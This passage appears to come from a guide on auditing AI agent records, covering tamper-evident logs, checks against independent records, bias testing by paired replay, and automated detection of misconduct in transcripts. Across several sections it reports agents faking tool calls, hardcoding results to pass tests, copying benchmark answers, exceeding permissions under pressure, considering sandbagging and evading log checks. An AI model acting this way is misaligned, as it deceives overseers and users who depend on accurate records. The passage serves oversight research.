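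Entries can still be rewritten until the next deposit, so a daily deposit leaves up to a day of entries exposed. Someone also has to compare the log with the deposited fingerprints. Crosby and Wallach (2009) stress in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. They also warn that a dishonest log-keeper could show different auditors different versions, each internally consistent. The ethics committee and an inspector would discover this only by comparing their fingerprints.

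To verify one entry in a chain, an outsider has to check many others. Crosby and Wallach instead arrange the fingerprints in a tree, combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains. For a log of 80 million events, this cuts the proof that one event belongs to the log from 800 megabytes to 3 kilobytes. The hospital could prove that one patient's label was in the protected log without handing over anyone else's entries.

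The hospital plans to remove clinic notes from its transcripts after testing for bias. Removing them would break the chain if the software calculated it from the notes themselves. *aiAuthZ* instead calculates the chain from a fingerprint of each text and stores the text separately in encrypted form. Staff can erase the text, log the erasure as a new entry, and still verify the chain, although nobody can then check what the note contained.

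### What an intact chain leaves open

An intact chain with an outside witness proves that nobody changed the entries after the deposit, but not that the entries were true or that the software recorded everything that happened.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding assistant, and then made the scaffold write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

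Dai and colleagues also found gaps that they had not created. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold, accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent several at once, the scaffold rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 had records that looked complete but were not, though nobody had tried to hide anything.

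Checking a log against a second record is more reliable than reading it carefully. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and mixed them with the originals. A Claude model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals, while panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that some omissions can't be detected by any check that uses only the log, even if the log is signed. For example, an agent that sends two approved emails produces the same log as one that sends those two and a third, unapproved email that it leaves out.

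### Where entries go missing

Many gaps come from ordinary faults. Software that holds its entries in memory until the end of a run will lose them all if it crashes. It should write one entry before each tool call and another after it, and send each to a different machine immediately. A request with no recorded result then shows where the run stopped, although the action may still have gone through.

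Agents often work in a container, a temporary and isolated workspace on a server. Resetting the container deletes any log stored inside it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined transcripts at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and found that most lacked some activity, partly because of resets. If a log lacks times, an investigator cannot match an action with the laboratory's or vendor's records. Each entry needs a time from the recorder's clock and a sequence number, since clocks on two machines may differ by several seconds.

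An agent may pass part of its task to a sub-agent whose log is stored elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues include the fingerprint of the parent agent's entry in the sub-agent's log. The parent's log should also contain the sub-agent's run number, so that a simple search can find run numbers with no matching log.

Actions outside the logged channel are the hardest to notice. If the hypothetical agent is allowed to run code, it could write a script that queries the laboratory database 200 times. The scaffold would log one tool call, "run script", and none of the queries. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly say that their system does not aim for completeness, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no record.

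### Matching the log with other records

The usual remedy comes from accounting. Auditors compare a firm's books with documents from banks and customers, and Zhao applies the same method to agents. In Zhao's invented example, an agent's signed log passes its check and contains three emails with attachments, but four appear in the records of the mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through. The comparison has to run in both directions, because tracing gateway entries to the log reveals omissions, and tracing log entries to the gateway reveals emails that the agent logged but never sent.

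| Independent record in the hypothetical trial | Who keeps it | What to compare | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory database's access log | Hospital's IT department | Each query, by patient and time | How the agent used the result |
| Network log | Hospital's IT department | Each outside connection | The content of encrypted messages |
| File history | Storage server | Each file created, changed or deleted | Files that the agent only read |
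| Bill or usage statement | Vendor | Number of calls and tokens per day | Which patient a missing call concerned |

Totals can agree by accident. If the agent's log and the database each contained 415 queries for 17 March, the log could still be missing three real queries and include three false ones. The hospital should match individual queries where it can, and use the vendor's bill mainly to find days that need a closer look.

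Dai and colleagues built a second record of this kind. Software outside the scaffold stored every message to and from the model, every program that started and every file that changed. On 84 runs, with the matching rules fixed in advance, comparing the two records detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms. Tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the error rate on runs of several days is unknown. The researchers also gave another model the matching rules and asked it to evade them, which it did by repeating genuine sentences from the record. A one-line change then stopped this method.

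The second record also has to cover both the model and its surroundings. In one test, Dai and colleagues set up a scaffold so that it changed failed software test results to passes before the model received them. The stored messages then contained the same false results as the log. Only the record of the programs exposed the change, and it did so in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. In the hospital's case, if the scaffold altered a kidney value before passing it on, the vendor's copy would match the log and only the laboratory database would differ.

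A mismatch should be explained before anyone is accused. The fourth email in Zhao's example could have come from a person using the agent's account. In another of Zhao's cases, the log that should have held a permission disappeared when staff moved it to new storage. Zhao leaves open whether permission was given and treats the lost log as a separate fault, which seems fairer than counting every missing permission as a breach.

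### Estimating how much is missing

If the log and the independent record share identifiers, a computer can compare every entry. If a person has to make each match, the team can draw a random sample from the independent record and look for each sampled action in the log. Wijk and colleagues did this with 100 messages.

The arithmetic is the same as for replays. If 3% of all actions were missing from the log, the chance of finding all 100 sampled actions would be 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5%. So if the team finds all 100, it can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 3% of the actions are missing. If the hypothetical agent made 10,000 queries, up to about 300 could still be unlogged. Finding every query in a sample of 300 lowers the limit to about 1%. If one query in a sample of 100 is missing, the limit rises to 4.7%.

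The sample has to come from the independent record, because a sample from the log can't include actions the log is missing. The estimate also covers only the kinds of action that the independent record contains, so even a perfect match with the laboratory database doesn't show whether the log is missing emails.

Sampling measures ordinary loss well but is unlikely to catch someone who removes a few damaging entries. If a staff member deleted five of the 10,000 queries, a sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance of including any of them. For patients whose cases are disputed, the hospital should match every action rather than a sample.

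### Keeping the recorder away from the recorded system

None of this works if the agent or its scaffold can write to both records, because a single fault could then damage both in the same way. An agent that can edit its transcript can also make a failed or forbidden action look acceptable. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The agent should therefore not have permission to change the record of its actions.

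Dai and colleagues put the recorder between the scaffold and the model, under separate accounts, and blocked every other network route. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. They also inspected 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A research team should therefore expect to add a separate recorder like this one, which was about 230 lines of code built from standard parts, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format.

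People need the same separation. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that even if a log accepts only additions, others must still trust its operator when the same organisation runs everything. The hypothetical hospital's IT department could run the recorder and give the research team read-only access to the log. The vendor's copies offer another check for as long as the vendor keeps them. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them exactly matched the team's own record.

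A system independent of the agent should also record approvals. In Zhao's example, the agent's chat window logged that a user had confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions had no permission for it. The hospital's login system, not the scaffold, should record that the nurse agreed with a label, though the entry would not show what she had understood.

The hospital must also decide what to do if the recorder fails. For patient screening, stopping the agent is probably best, because an hour's delay does less harm than an hour of labels that nobody can check. If an intruder takes over the recorder, later entries become unreliable, though a witness's fingerprints still protect the earlier ones.

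### What storage and reading cost

Storing text is cheap. A hypothetical project with 10,000 runs of a million tokens each would produce 10 billion tokens, which take up 40 gigabytes at about four bytes per token. The table assumes that storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month and reading costs $2 per million tokens.

| Item | Assumption | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, with each message stored once | 4 bytes per token | 40 gigabytes | $0.80 a month |
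| Text, with the whole conversation stored again at every step | 100 equal steps per run | About 2 terabytes | $40 a month |
| Environment snapshots, changes only | 5 gigabytes once, then 50 megabytes per run | 505 gigabytes | $10 a month |
| Environment snapshots, full copies | 5 gigabytes per run | 50 terabytes | $1,000 a month |
| One reading of all the text by a model | $2 per million tokens | 10 billion tokens | $20,000 each time |

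Keeping the 40 gigabytes for the 25 years that EU trial rules require would cost $240, about 1% of the price of one reading. Fingerprints would add little to the storage and computing needed. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system used 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds per event, so two million events would need about one gigabyte of storage and a minute and a half of computing.

Logs grow much faster when they store the same content repeatedly. Many agents send the whole conversation back to the model at every step, and a poorly designed recorder saves all of it each time. Dai and colleagues' second record took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, because two scaffolds rewrote their entire file at each step and the researchers kept every version. Without the repeated content, it would have needed only 1.08 times the space of those logs.

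Snapshots of the agent's environment are larger still. Full copies would increase the project's storage more than a thousandfold, and a full copy after each of 100 steps would take 5 petabytes. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* warns that logs, experimental files and dataset versions can reach terabytes. Teams can save most of this space by storing the common starting point once and then only what each run changed. They should test that they can rebuild an environment from these pieces, since one damaged starting copy would make all 10,000 snapshots useless.

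Reading soon becomes the larger expense, because each new question may require rereading the text. Wijk and colleagues spent roughly $400,000 in model credits on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Human reading is slower. Zorz calculates that someone who read one action a minute without a break would need twelve days to read the 17,600 actions of a single intrusion. An ordinary text search costs almost nothing, so the hypothetical project could first use one to find the runs in which a tool call failed. If those were 5% of the total, a model could read them for $1,000.

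## Testing the record for bias

Unequal treatment usually becomes visible only across many transcripts, unlike a failed tool call, which a text search can find in one. If the hypothetical agent rejects a woman with ambiguous notes and passes a man with equally ambiguous ones, each transcript may look reasonable by itself. The hospital therefore has to count labels across all 2,000 records and then rerun some of them. Published results for similar tools will not help much. *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) found a lack of bias analyses for language models that match patients to trials.

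### Choosing the outcome and the groups

The hospital should decide what to compare before anyone looks at the results, and log that decision with the date. Otherwise staff could try one comparison after another until they found a reassuring one. In this example, a patient passes if the agent assigns "eligible" or "unclear", two of its three labels, because "unclear" leaves the patient in consideration. More patients therefore pass than the roughly 470 the agent would label "eligible" based on the earlier accuracy figures. The hospital compares 1,200 men (group A) with 800 women (group B).

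The transcripts also record other outcomes. For example, the agent might retry a failed laboratory search more often for men, or accept their old kidney tests more readily. Comparing these outcomes can show where unequal treatment begins, but each comparison increases the chance of a false alarm, so it is best to name one main comparison and treat the rest as exploratory.

### Comparing pass rates

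The agent passes 420 of the 1,200 men (35%) and 224 of the 800 women (28%). The gap is 7 percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates is 0.80. Under US hiring guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. This result is exactly at that threshold, although the guidelines do not cover clinical trials. With this many patients, the data are consistent with any true ratio from about 0.70 to 0.92.

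To see whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician divides it by its expected random variation:

z = (p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n<sub>A</sub> + 1/n<sub>B</sub>))

Here p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> are the two pass rates, n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> are the group sizes, and p is the overall pass rate, 32.2%. The result is 0.07 ÷ 0.0213, or about 3.3. If the agent passed men and women at the same underlying rate, a gap this large would appear about once in 1,000 trials.

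Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the test does not show that the agent treated similar patients differently. A smaller share of the women than of the men might have qualified or had a recent kidney test on file. Equal pass rates would not have ruled out bias either, since the women should have passed more often if a larger share of them qualified.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) describe how a raw comparison can easily mislead. In one part of their hiring audit, rewording the instructions appeared to shift the result against applicants with Black names by 0.32 points, but the Black and White names were on different applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

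### Replaying records with one cue changed

A paired replay removes this problem by comparing each patient with herself. The hospital takes the logged inputs for the 800 women and changes every word that indicates sex, and nothing else. It supplies the logged results of the tool calls, with the same change, instead of querying the live database, which would reveal the patient's real sex. Before the replay, a doctor should remove any record in which sex has a medical meaning. Young excluded pregnancy cases and left 22 other sex-linked cases out of the paired comparison. Kidney values also need care because common formulas for kidney function already take sex into account.

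The hospital also replays the same 800 records with nothing changed. At 11 cents per patient, both replays together would cost about $176.

| Replay of the 800 women's records | From reject to pass | From pass to reject | All changes | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex changed to male | 62 | 34 | 96 (12%) | 28 more pass (3.5 points) |
| Nothing changed | 33 | 31 | 64 (8%) | 2 more pass (0.25 points) |

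McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the records that changed. If the patient's sex made no difference, about as many should move in one direction as in the other. The statistic is (62 − 34)² ÷ (62 + 34), or 8.2, and a value at least that large would arise by chance about four times in 1,000 (p = 0.004). The wording of the patient's sex therefore affected the labels. It accounts for 3.5 of the 7 points, with a margin of error from about 1 to 6. The other 3.5 points could reflect real differences in health, or a bias that works through something else in the notes, such as how doctors describe women's symptoms.

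In the unchanged replay, 64 labels still changed, so ordinary randomness in the model's output probably accounts for most of the 96 changes in the first replay. Nobody can pick one of the 62 women and conclude that she lost a place because of her sex. To establish that, the hospital would have to run both versions of her record through the model many times.

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this randomness by running a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases. The agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no set criteria. Across six models the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so each team has to measure the rate for its own system.

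They also show why the number of changed labels is a poor measure of bias. If a different cue shifts a patient's chance of passing by δ, then

expected rate of change = average rate for unchanged replays + δ²

A shift of 10 points adds only 1 point to the rate of change, so a real bias is easy to miss. The direction of the changes is more informative, although opposite effects in different patients can cancel out. For example, in Young's audit of emergency triage, Nemotron-3-Super changed its urgency rating in 43.8% of pairs, more than any other model, but the changes were almost balanced between the sexes. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed fewer ratings, but it rated the female version less urgent about twice as often as the male version.

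According to the formula, if the male wording had raised every woman's chance of passing by 3.5 points, the share of the hypothetical agent's labels that changed would have risen by about 0.1 points, or one patient in 800. It actually rose by 4 points, or 32 patients. This suggests that sex mattered a great deal for some patients and hardly at all for most. Staff could start by reading the transcripts of patients whose label changed only when the sex did.

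### Checking errors against human judgement

Neither step so far shows whether the agent's labels were right. To check them, doctors have to apply the trial's criteria to the records, including the rejected ones, without seeing the label or the patient's sex. Suppose they find that 20% of the men and 20% of the women qualified.

| | Men (group A) | Women (group B) |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,200 | 800 |
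| Passed by the agent | 420 (35%) | 224 (28%) |
| Qualified, according to the doctors | 240 | 160 |
| Qualified but rejected | 12 of 240 (5%) | 19 of 160 (12%) |
| Not qualified but passed | 192 of 960 (20%) | 83 of 640 (13%) |

The agent missed qualified women more than twice as often as qualified men, a difference that chance would produce about once in 100 times. These misses explain only 1.4 points of the 7-point gap in pass rates. The other 5.6 come from unqualified men who passed, perhaps because the agent gave them the benefit of the doubt by labeling them "unclear". Those men gained little, since the trial would turn them away later. The harm to the 19 qualified women it missed is more serious, but the pass rates alone would not have shown that these misses were such a small part of the gap.

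This step is by far the most expensive. Reviewing each of the 1,356 rejected records once would cost about $47,000, at the $34.75 per record estimated for conventional screening. Reviewing a random sample would cost less, but the sample, like the retained transcripts, would contain too few missed patients to compare the sexes.

The doctors may also share the agent's bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites an emergency-department study in which 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain scores received an opioid. An agent that agreed perfectly with such doctors would copy their bias. Hiding the patient's sex helps, and so does having two doctors apply written criteria separately and logging where they disagree.

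### Allowing for the number of comparisons

With a threshold of p = 0.05, one comparison in 20 will, on average, raise a false alarm even if the agent is fair. A team that makes 20 independent comparisons has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.0025.

Suppose the hospital had made 20 comparisons, and only the three above had low p-values: 0.001 for the pass rates, 0.004 for the replay and 0.01 for the missed patients. Only the pass rates would remain significant under the Bonferroni correction or the Holm correction, which relaxes the threshold slightly after each significant result. The Benjamini–Hochberg method would also count the replay as significant, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings instead of the chance of any false alarm.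 This makes it suitable for a first search for problems, while Holm is better suited to a finding that could lead to an accusation.

If the hospital had named the replay in advance as its only main test, the result would need no correction for multiple tests. Without the dated plan in the log, an outsider can't judge how strong the evidence is, because the p-value of 0.004 could have come from one planned test or been the lowest of 50.

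### What audits of hiring and medicine have found

Audits of current models have reached different conclusions about whether group bias exists and whom it favours. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of invented job applicants who were identical except for a typically Black or White name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points, accepting only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. Every later model showed either no clear gap or one in favour of Black names, up to 3.0 points. Two of these later gaps were no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues assumed that a temperature of zero made each answer repeatable, which is often untrue, but the direction of the changes is still sound evidence.

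Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and varied only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. When the models ranked several applicants, the advantage of being listed first was about as large as any group effect. To check that their method could detect bias, the researchers planted disparities in the triage rankings. The method measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish the smallest planted gaps from zero. The hypothetical hospital could test its replay method in the same way, by secretly instructing a copy of its agent to disfavour women and checking whether the replay revealed the bias.

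Models can also recognise when they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models the same application under four names side by side, the models ranked all four equally. When asked afterwards about the purpose of such requests, the models called them fairness or bias tests 89% of the time. A replay of logged records is harder to recognise as a test, because the model receives one ordinary patient's record at a time.

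The medical results are just as mixed. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 demographic versions. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and the differences remained statistically significant after correction. The pain-management audit tested 24 configurations of 17 models and found no statistically significant differences after correction in any of its 1,386 comparisons. However, the share of responses that gave the same White male reference patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model.

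The studies used different models, tasks and cues, so their findings may not contradict each other. But because the findings differ, a result for one model is weak evidence about another, and a hospital that changes its model or the model's instructions should repeat the test.

### Prestige and style in AI peer review

Journals and conferences increasingly use language models to help review papers, and the clearest bias in this use concerns the author's university. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o-mini ten published papers under the names of invented authors from Harvard, Stanford and two much less prestigious universities nearby. Across 402,500 responses, the model's quality scores as editor were about 1% lower for the less prestigious pair. This difference remained significant after the Holm correction in all three scientific fields, but most effects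 of gender and race did not. The model also recommended rejection in 7.2% of cases for the less prestigious pair, compared with 6.7% for Harvard and Stanford, though this result was weaker. The papers had already passed peer review, so the effect might be larger for borderline submissions.

A final score can hide part of such a preference. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, had nine models review 252 conference papers while changing one detail about the author at a time. For accepted papers, one small model, Ministral 8B, gave authors from higher- and lower-ranked universities the same whole-number rating in 94% of comparisons. The researchers also calculated an average rating from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible score. Authors from the higher-ranked university received the higher average in 69% of comparisons, and those from the lower-ranked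 one did in 27%. This kind of preference is visible only in a log that includes token probabilities.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found no effect of affiliation in two open-weight models. Their average scores differed by less than 0.1 points out of 10 whether the authors were hidden, prestigious or obscure. But when the same models saw only the text, they gave about 7 to nearly all papers that human reviewers had scored between 3.4 and 6.8 on average. They also detected only 12% of 145 planted errors. The result is weak evidence of fairness, because a reviewer that hardly distinguishes good papers from bad ones has little opportunity to show favouritism.

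Removing the author's name helps only partly, because a model can sometimes still identify the author. Before Howell and colleagues disguised their ten papers, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of them. Writing style can also influence the score. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, rewrote 504 papers in more and less confident language, and the models consistently preferred the confident versions. Differences between native and non-native styles of English had a much smaller effect that varied by model. The cautious versions contained about nine times as many hedging expressions as the originals, so confident writing probably has a smaller advantage among ordinary papers.

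### How labelling choices change a study's conclusions

A model can also skew research without treating any group unequally. Social scientists now use language models to label thousands of texts, for example as left-wing or right-wing, and compare the totals. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how much the results depend on the choice of model and prompt. They used 18 models, with several prompts per task, to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published studies. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with both human labels and the models' labels.

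Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, counting false findings, missed differences and reversed differences. Random labels did so in 53%. Some labels that scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure still produced wrong conclusions half the time. Errors that are more common in one party's texts than in another's can create or hide a difference between the parties.

The same freedom makes cheating easy. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed the difference. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend documenting every combination tried and fixing the choices in advance. If only the final prompt were logged, a reader could not tell from the log whether the study had been manipulated.

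They also tested remedies that use human labels. Using only 100 human labels and no model labels kept false findings to about 10%, compared with 30 to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of the two. But such a small sample misses many real differences, and statistical corrections that use both kinds of label also miss more of them.

The models in that study date from the GPT-4o period, and later work only partly confirms its findings. In posts about a parallel study in political science, Eddie Yang (2025) reported low agreement between models and the original labels, and only moderate agreement among the models. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found more favourable results with 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 published studies and labelled them independently, following the same written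 rules as the models. Recent models agreed with the human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, and most disagreements were over texts that people also disagreed on. Clearer rules improved agreement.

This weakens Baumann and colleagues' use of human labels as the truth, although they had removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed. It does not remove the danger to conclusions, because two labellers can agree on most texts and still differ on the few that decide a close result. Other studies from 2026 confirm that the setup still matters:

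- *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that rearranging the clauses of a prompt shifted labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings of the same meaning.
- *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) found that a model could repeat its own labels and still give a different total under another reasonable task design. The choice of design and model raised the variance of the estimates about 77-fold for offensive language and 111-fold for hate speech, so honest error margins would be roughly nine or ten times as wide as the usual ones.
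- McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models and found that combinations of choices mattered more than any single choice, which makes it risky to test the prompt and the model separately.

*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) measures how many labels change when a researcher replays a prompt unchanged, when they reword the definition, and when they replace it with a competing one. The researcher can then compare the three rates to tell whether a result depends on the concept or only on the wording.

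### When group membership is unknown

All these comparisons require knowing which group each person belongs to. Hospitals nearly always record sex, but they may not record ethnic group, disability or income, and the hypothetical transcripts record only sex and age band. Some auditors guess ethnic group from names. *AgentFairBench* (2026) calls its name lists a deliberately coarse proxy, because the signal varies from name to name and also reflects social class.

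Guessing which group people belong to usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose the hospital had guessed who was in group A and group B instead of recording it, and was right 80% of the time. If the mistakes had nothing to do with the labels, the two guessed groups would pass at 34% and 30%, and the gap would shrink from 7 points to about 4. The z value would fall from 3.3 to 1.9, just below the usual threshold, so a real difference would look like chance. If the mistakes were related to the labels, the gap could look larger than it was.

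It is better to ask patients directly and store the answers in the locked linking file. A statistician with access to that file could calculate the pass rates and give the research team only the totals. Patients who decline to answer should form their own category, since they may differ from the rest.

A replay avoids part of the problem because it doesn't need a record of each patient's group. The hospital can insert a cue to group membership, such as a name, into any patient's notes and see whether the label changes. This tests how the agent reacts to the cue, but not how it treated real members of the group. The pain-management audit used two names for each group so that a reaction to one name would not be mistaken for a reaction to the group.

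### When groups are small

A test for bias can miss a large gap if one of the groups is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 35% and 28%, the hospital needs about 690 patients in each group. If one ethnic group had only 40 patients, the gap would have to reach roughly 20 points for the same chance of detection. A report of "no significant difference" would then be little evidence that there was no gap. The first study in the pain-management audit had the same limit and could not rule out differences of about 20 points in opioid decisions.

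The hospital should therefore state in advance how large a gap would matter, and report the range of gaps consistent with its data. Replaying the 40 records many times would measure precisely how the agent responds to those patients, but the sample would still be only 40 patients, who might not resemble the next 40. Combining results from several hospitals helps more, if they all used the same model and instructions. Merging several small ethnic groups into one is riskier, because opposite gaps could cancel out.

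### When definitions of fairness conflict

Even with perfect data, people may disagree about what fair treatment means. If 25% of the men and 15% of the women had qualified, for example, people may disagree about whether an agent that made errors at the same rate for both groups treated them fairly.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified patients who pass | 90% | 90% |
| Unqualified patients who pass | 10% | 10% |
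| All patients who pass | 30% | 22% |
| Passed patients who really qualify | 75% | 61% |

Someone who wants equal error rates would call this agent fair, but someone who wants equal pass rates would object to the ratio of 0.73, and a nurse might object that "pass" is less reliable for women. No adjustment could satisfy all three. Young cites a proof by Chouldechova that when two groups qualify at different rates, predictions cannot be equally reliable for both and also have equal error rates, except in extreme cases. Young's results include a related conflict, in which DeepSeek-V3.1 tended to rate women as less urgent in the paired test, although its ratings predicted hospital admission about equally well for both sexes.

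Because these definitions of fairness conflict, somebody has to choose one and defend it. The conflict doesn't make fairness too subjective to measure, as researchers sometimes conclude. For the hypothetical trial, the strongest candidate is the share of qualified patients whom the agent misses, because a missed patient loses the chance of treatment and the trial loses evidence about people like her. Pass rates are easier to calculate and can serve as an early warning. The ethics committee should approve the choice before screening starts, and the audit trail should include the reasons for it.

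## Finding cheating, fabrication and unauthorised acts in the record

Unlike bias, cheating or fabrication may show in a single transcript, but someone has to find it. A person spending ten minutes on each transcript would need about 1,670 hours to read 10,000 of them. Researchers therefore use language models to search transcripts for specified kinds of behaviour. These models make mistakes, and an investigator needs to know how often before acting on anything they flag.

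Automated readers do find problems in transcripts that scores don't show. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used them on transcripts from four benchmarks. In eight cases, an agent that should have researched a question on the web instead found the benchmark's answers on a dataset-sharing site or in a paper. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their code so that it would pass the tests, and some booked flights with the wrong credit card. The readers also found that one scaffold mistakenly gave the agent real test questions as worked examples, so Kapoor and colleagues had to exclude runs they had already paid for.

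### Deciding what counts

"Did the agent cheat?" is too vague a question for a person or a model to answer consistently. Kirgis and colleagues advise investigators to decide the purpose of the search first, because it determines how much proof they need. If they want to know whether a coding agent ever deleted a database, the automated reader should flag anything doubtful, since deletions are rare and easy to confirm by hand. Estimating how often agents cheat takes more care, because false alarms and missed cases both distort the estimate.

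The record also has to contain whatever the definition of cheating depends on. If an agent copied an answer, nobody can tell whether it cheated without knowing what its instructions allowed. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built automated transcript readers for four kinds of flaw, including answers left where the agent could find them. On a benchmark that asks agents to break into websites, the readers flagged almost every transcript, probably because the task itself was to hunt for hidden information.

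| Behaviour | What to look for | What else the reader needs | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on a test | An answer obtained by a route the task forbids | The full instructions | The instructions allowed it |
| Fabrication | A reported value that no tool call or calculation produced | The output files and an independent record of tool calls | The log lost the call |
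| Unauthorised act | An action outside the agent's permissions | The permissions in force at that time | Someone approved it in another system |
| Undisclosed change of method | A run that differs from the method in the paper | The finished paper | The paper mentions the change in an appendix |

Anyone defining misconduct must also decide whether merely considering it counts. Kirgis and colleagues include a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming in a test and then answered honestly. Safety researchers want to know about such reasoning, but it matters less in an inquiry into research misconduct, since the reported result was correct.

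In the hypothetical heart-failure trial, a usable definition would be: "The agent based the kidney criterion on a test more than three months old, and its stated reason did not mention the test's age." An ordinary program can check the first half by comparing dates. Only the second half needs an automated reader, which can make fewer kinds of mistake on such a narrow task.

### From a question to a rubric

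The next step is to read a sample of transcripts by hand. Kirgis and colleagues compare this stage to a funnel. The investigator starts with a general question, reads examples to see what could be mistaken for the behaviour, and narrows the question into a list of conditions. The result is a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a transcript shows the behaviour.

Their study of the airline customer-service benchmark began when they noticed that agents almost never succeeded on some tasks, and that more capable models failed more often than weaker ones on others. Both patterns suggested that the tasks were at fault. They wrote a five-step rubric for a model to apply to each task. The model checks whether the run failed, whether the agent still followed the airline's policy, whether it did what the customer had reasonably asked, whether the answer key conflicted with the policy or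 the database, and whether the instructions were ambiguous. It flags a task as faulty only if every step supports that conclusion, and it has to cite evidence from the transcript.

Kirgis and colleagues wrote a second rubric for unauthorised acts. It covers cases in which a customer pressed for something the policy forbade, such as an improper refund, and the agent gave in. It does not count the same refund made by mistake without any pressure. They applied the rubric to 13 sound tasks in which the simulated customer was instructed to push. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same reliability score on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in, a difference that an airline comparing only their scores would miss.

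Rare behaviour makes a rubric hard to develop, because a sample may contain no examples. Mohl and colleagues therefore altered some tasks to contain known flaws. They used these transcripts only to improve the instructions for their automated readers, and measured performance on unaltered transcripts they had not used in development. This separation matters because a rubric that someone has adjusted twenty times to fit the same 50 transcripts will look better on those 50 than on new ones.

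### Measuring the automated reader's mistakes

To measure errors, people label a set of transcripts and compare their labels with the model's. Two figures matter most. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that the model flags. On the airline benchmark, GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks as faulty. Of these, 23 were among the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues had judged faulty by hand, so its precision was 66% and its recall 92%. F1 combines the two:

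F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. GPT-5's F1 was 0.77, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.83, with a precision of 73% and a recall of 96%. These scores are less impressive than they seem, because half of the 50 tasks were faulty. A program that flagged every task without reading any of them would have had a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67.

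Human labels are imperfect too. A team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks by hand and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of them. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 40, nearly as many as the Amazon team. This may slightly overstate the model's agreement, because Kirgis and colleagues made their final manual check after seeing a first set of automated labels.

Mohl and colleagues tested two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on transcripts from several benchmarks. Their results varied much more.

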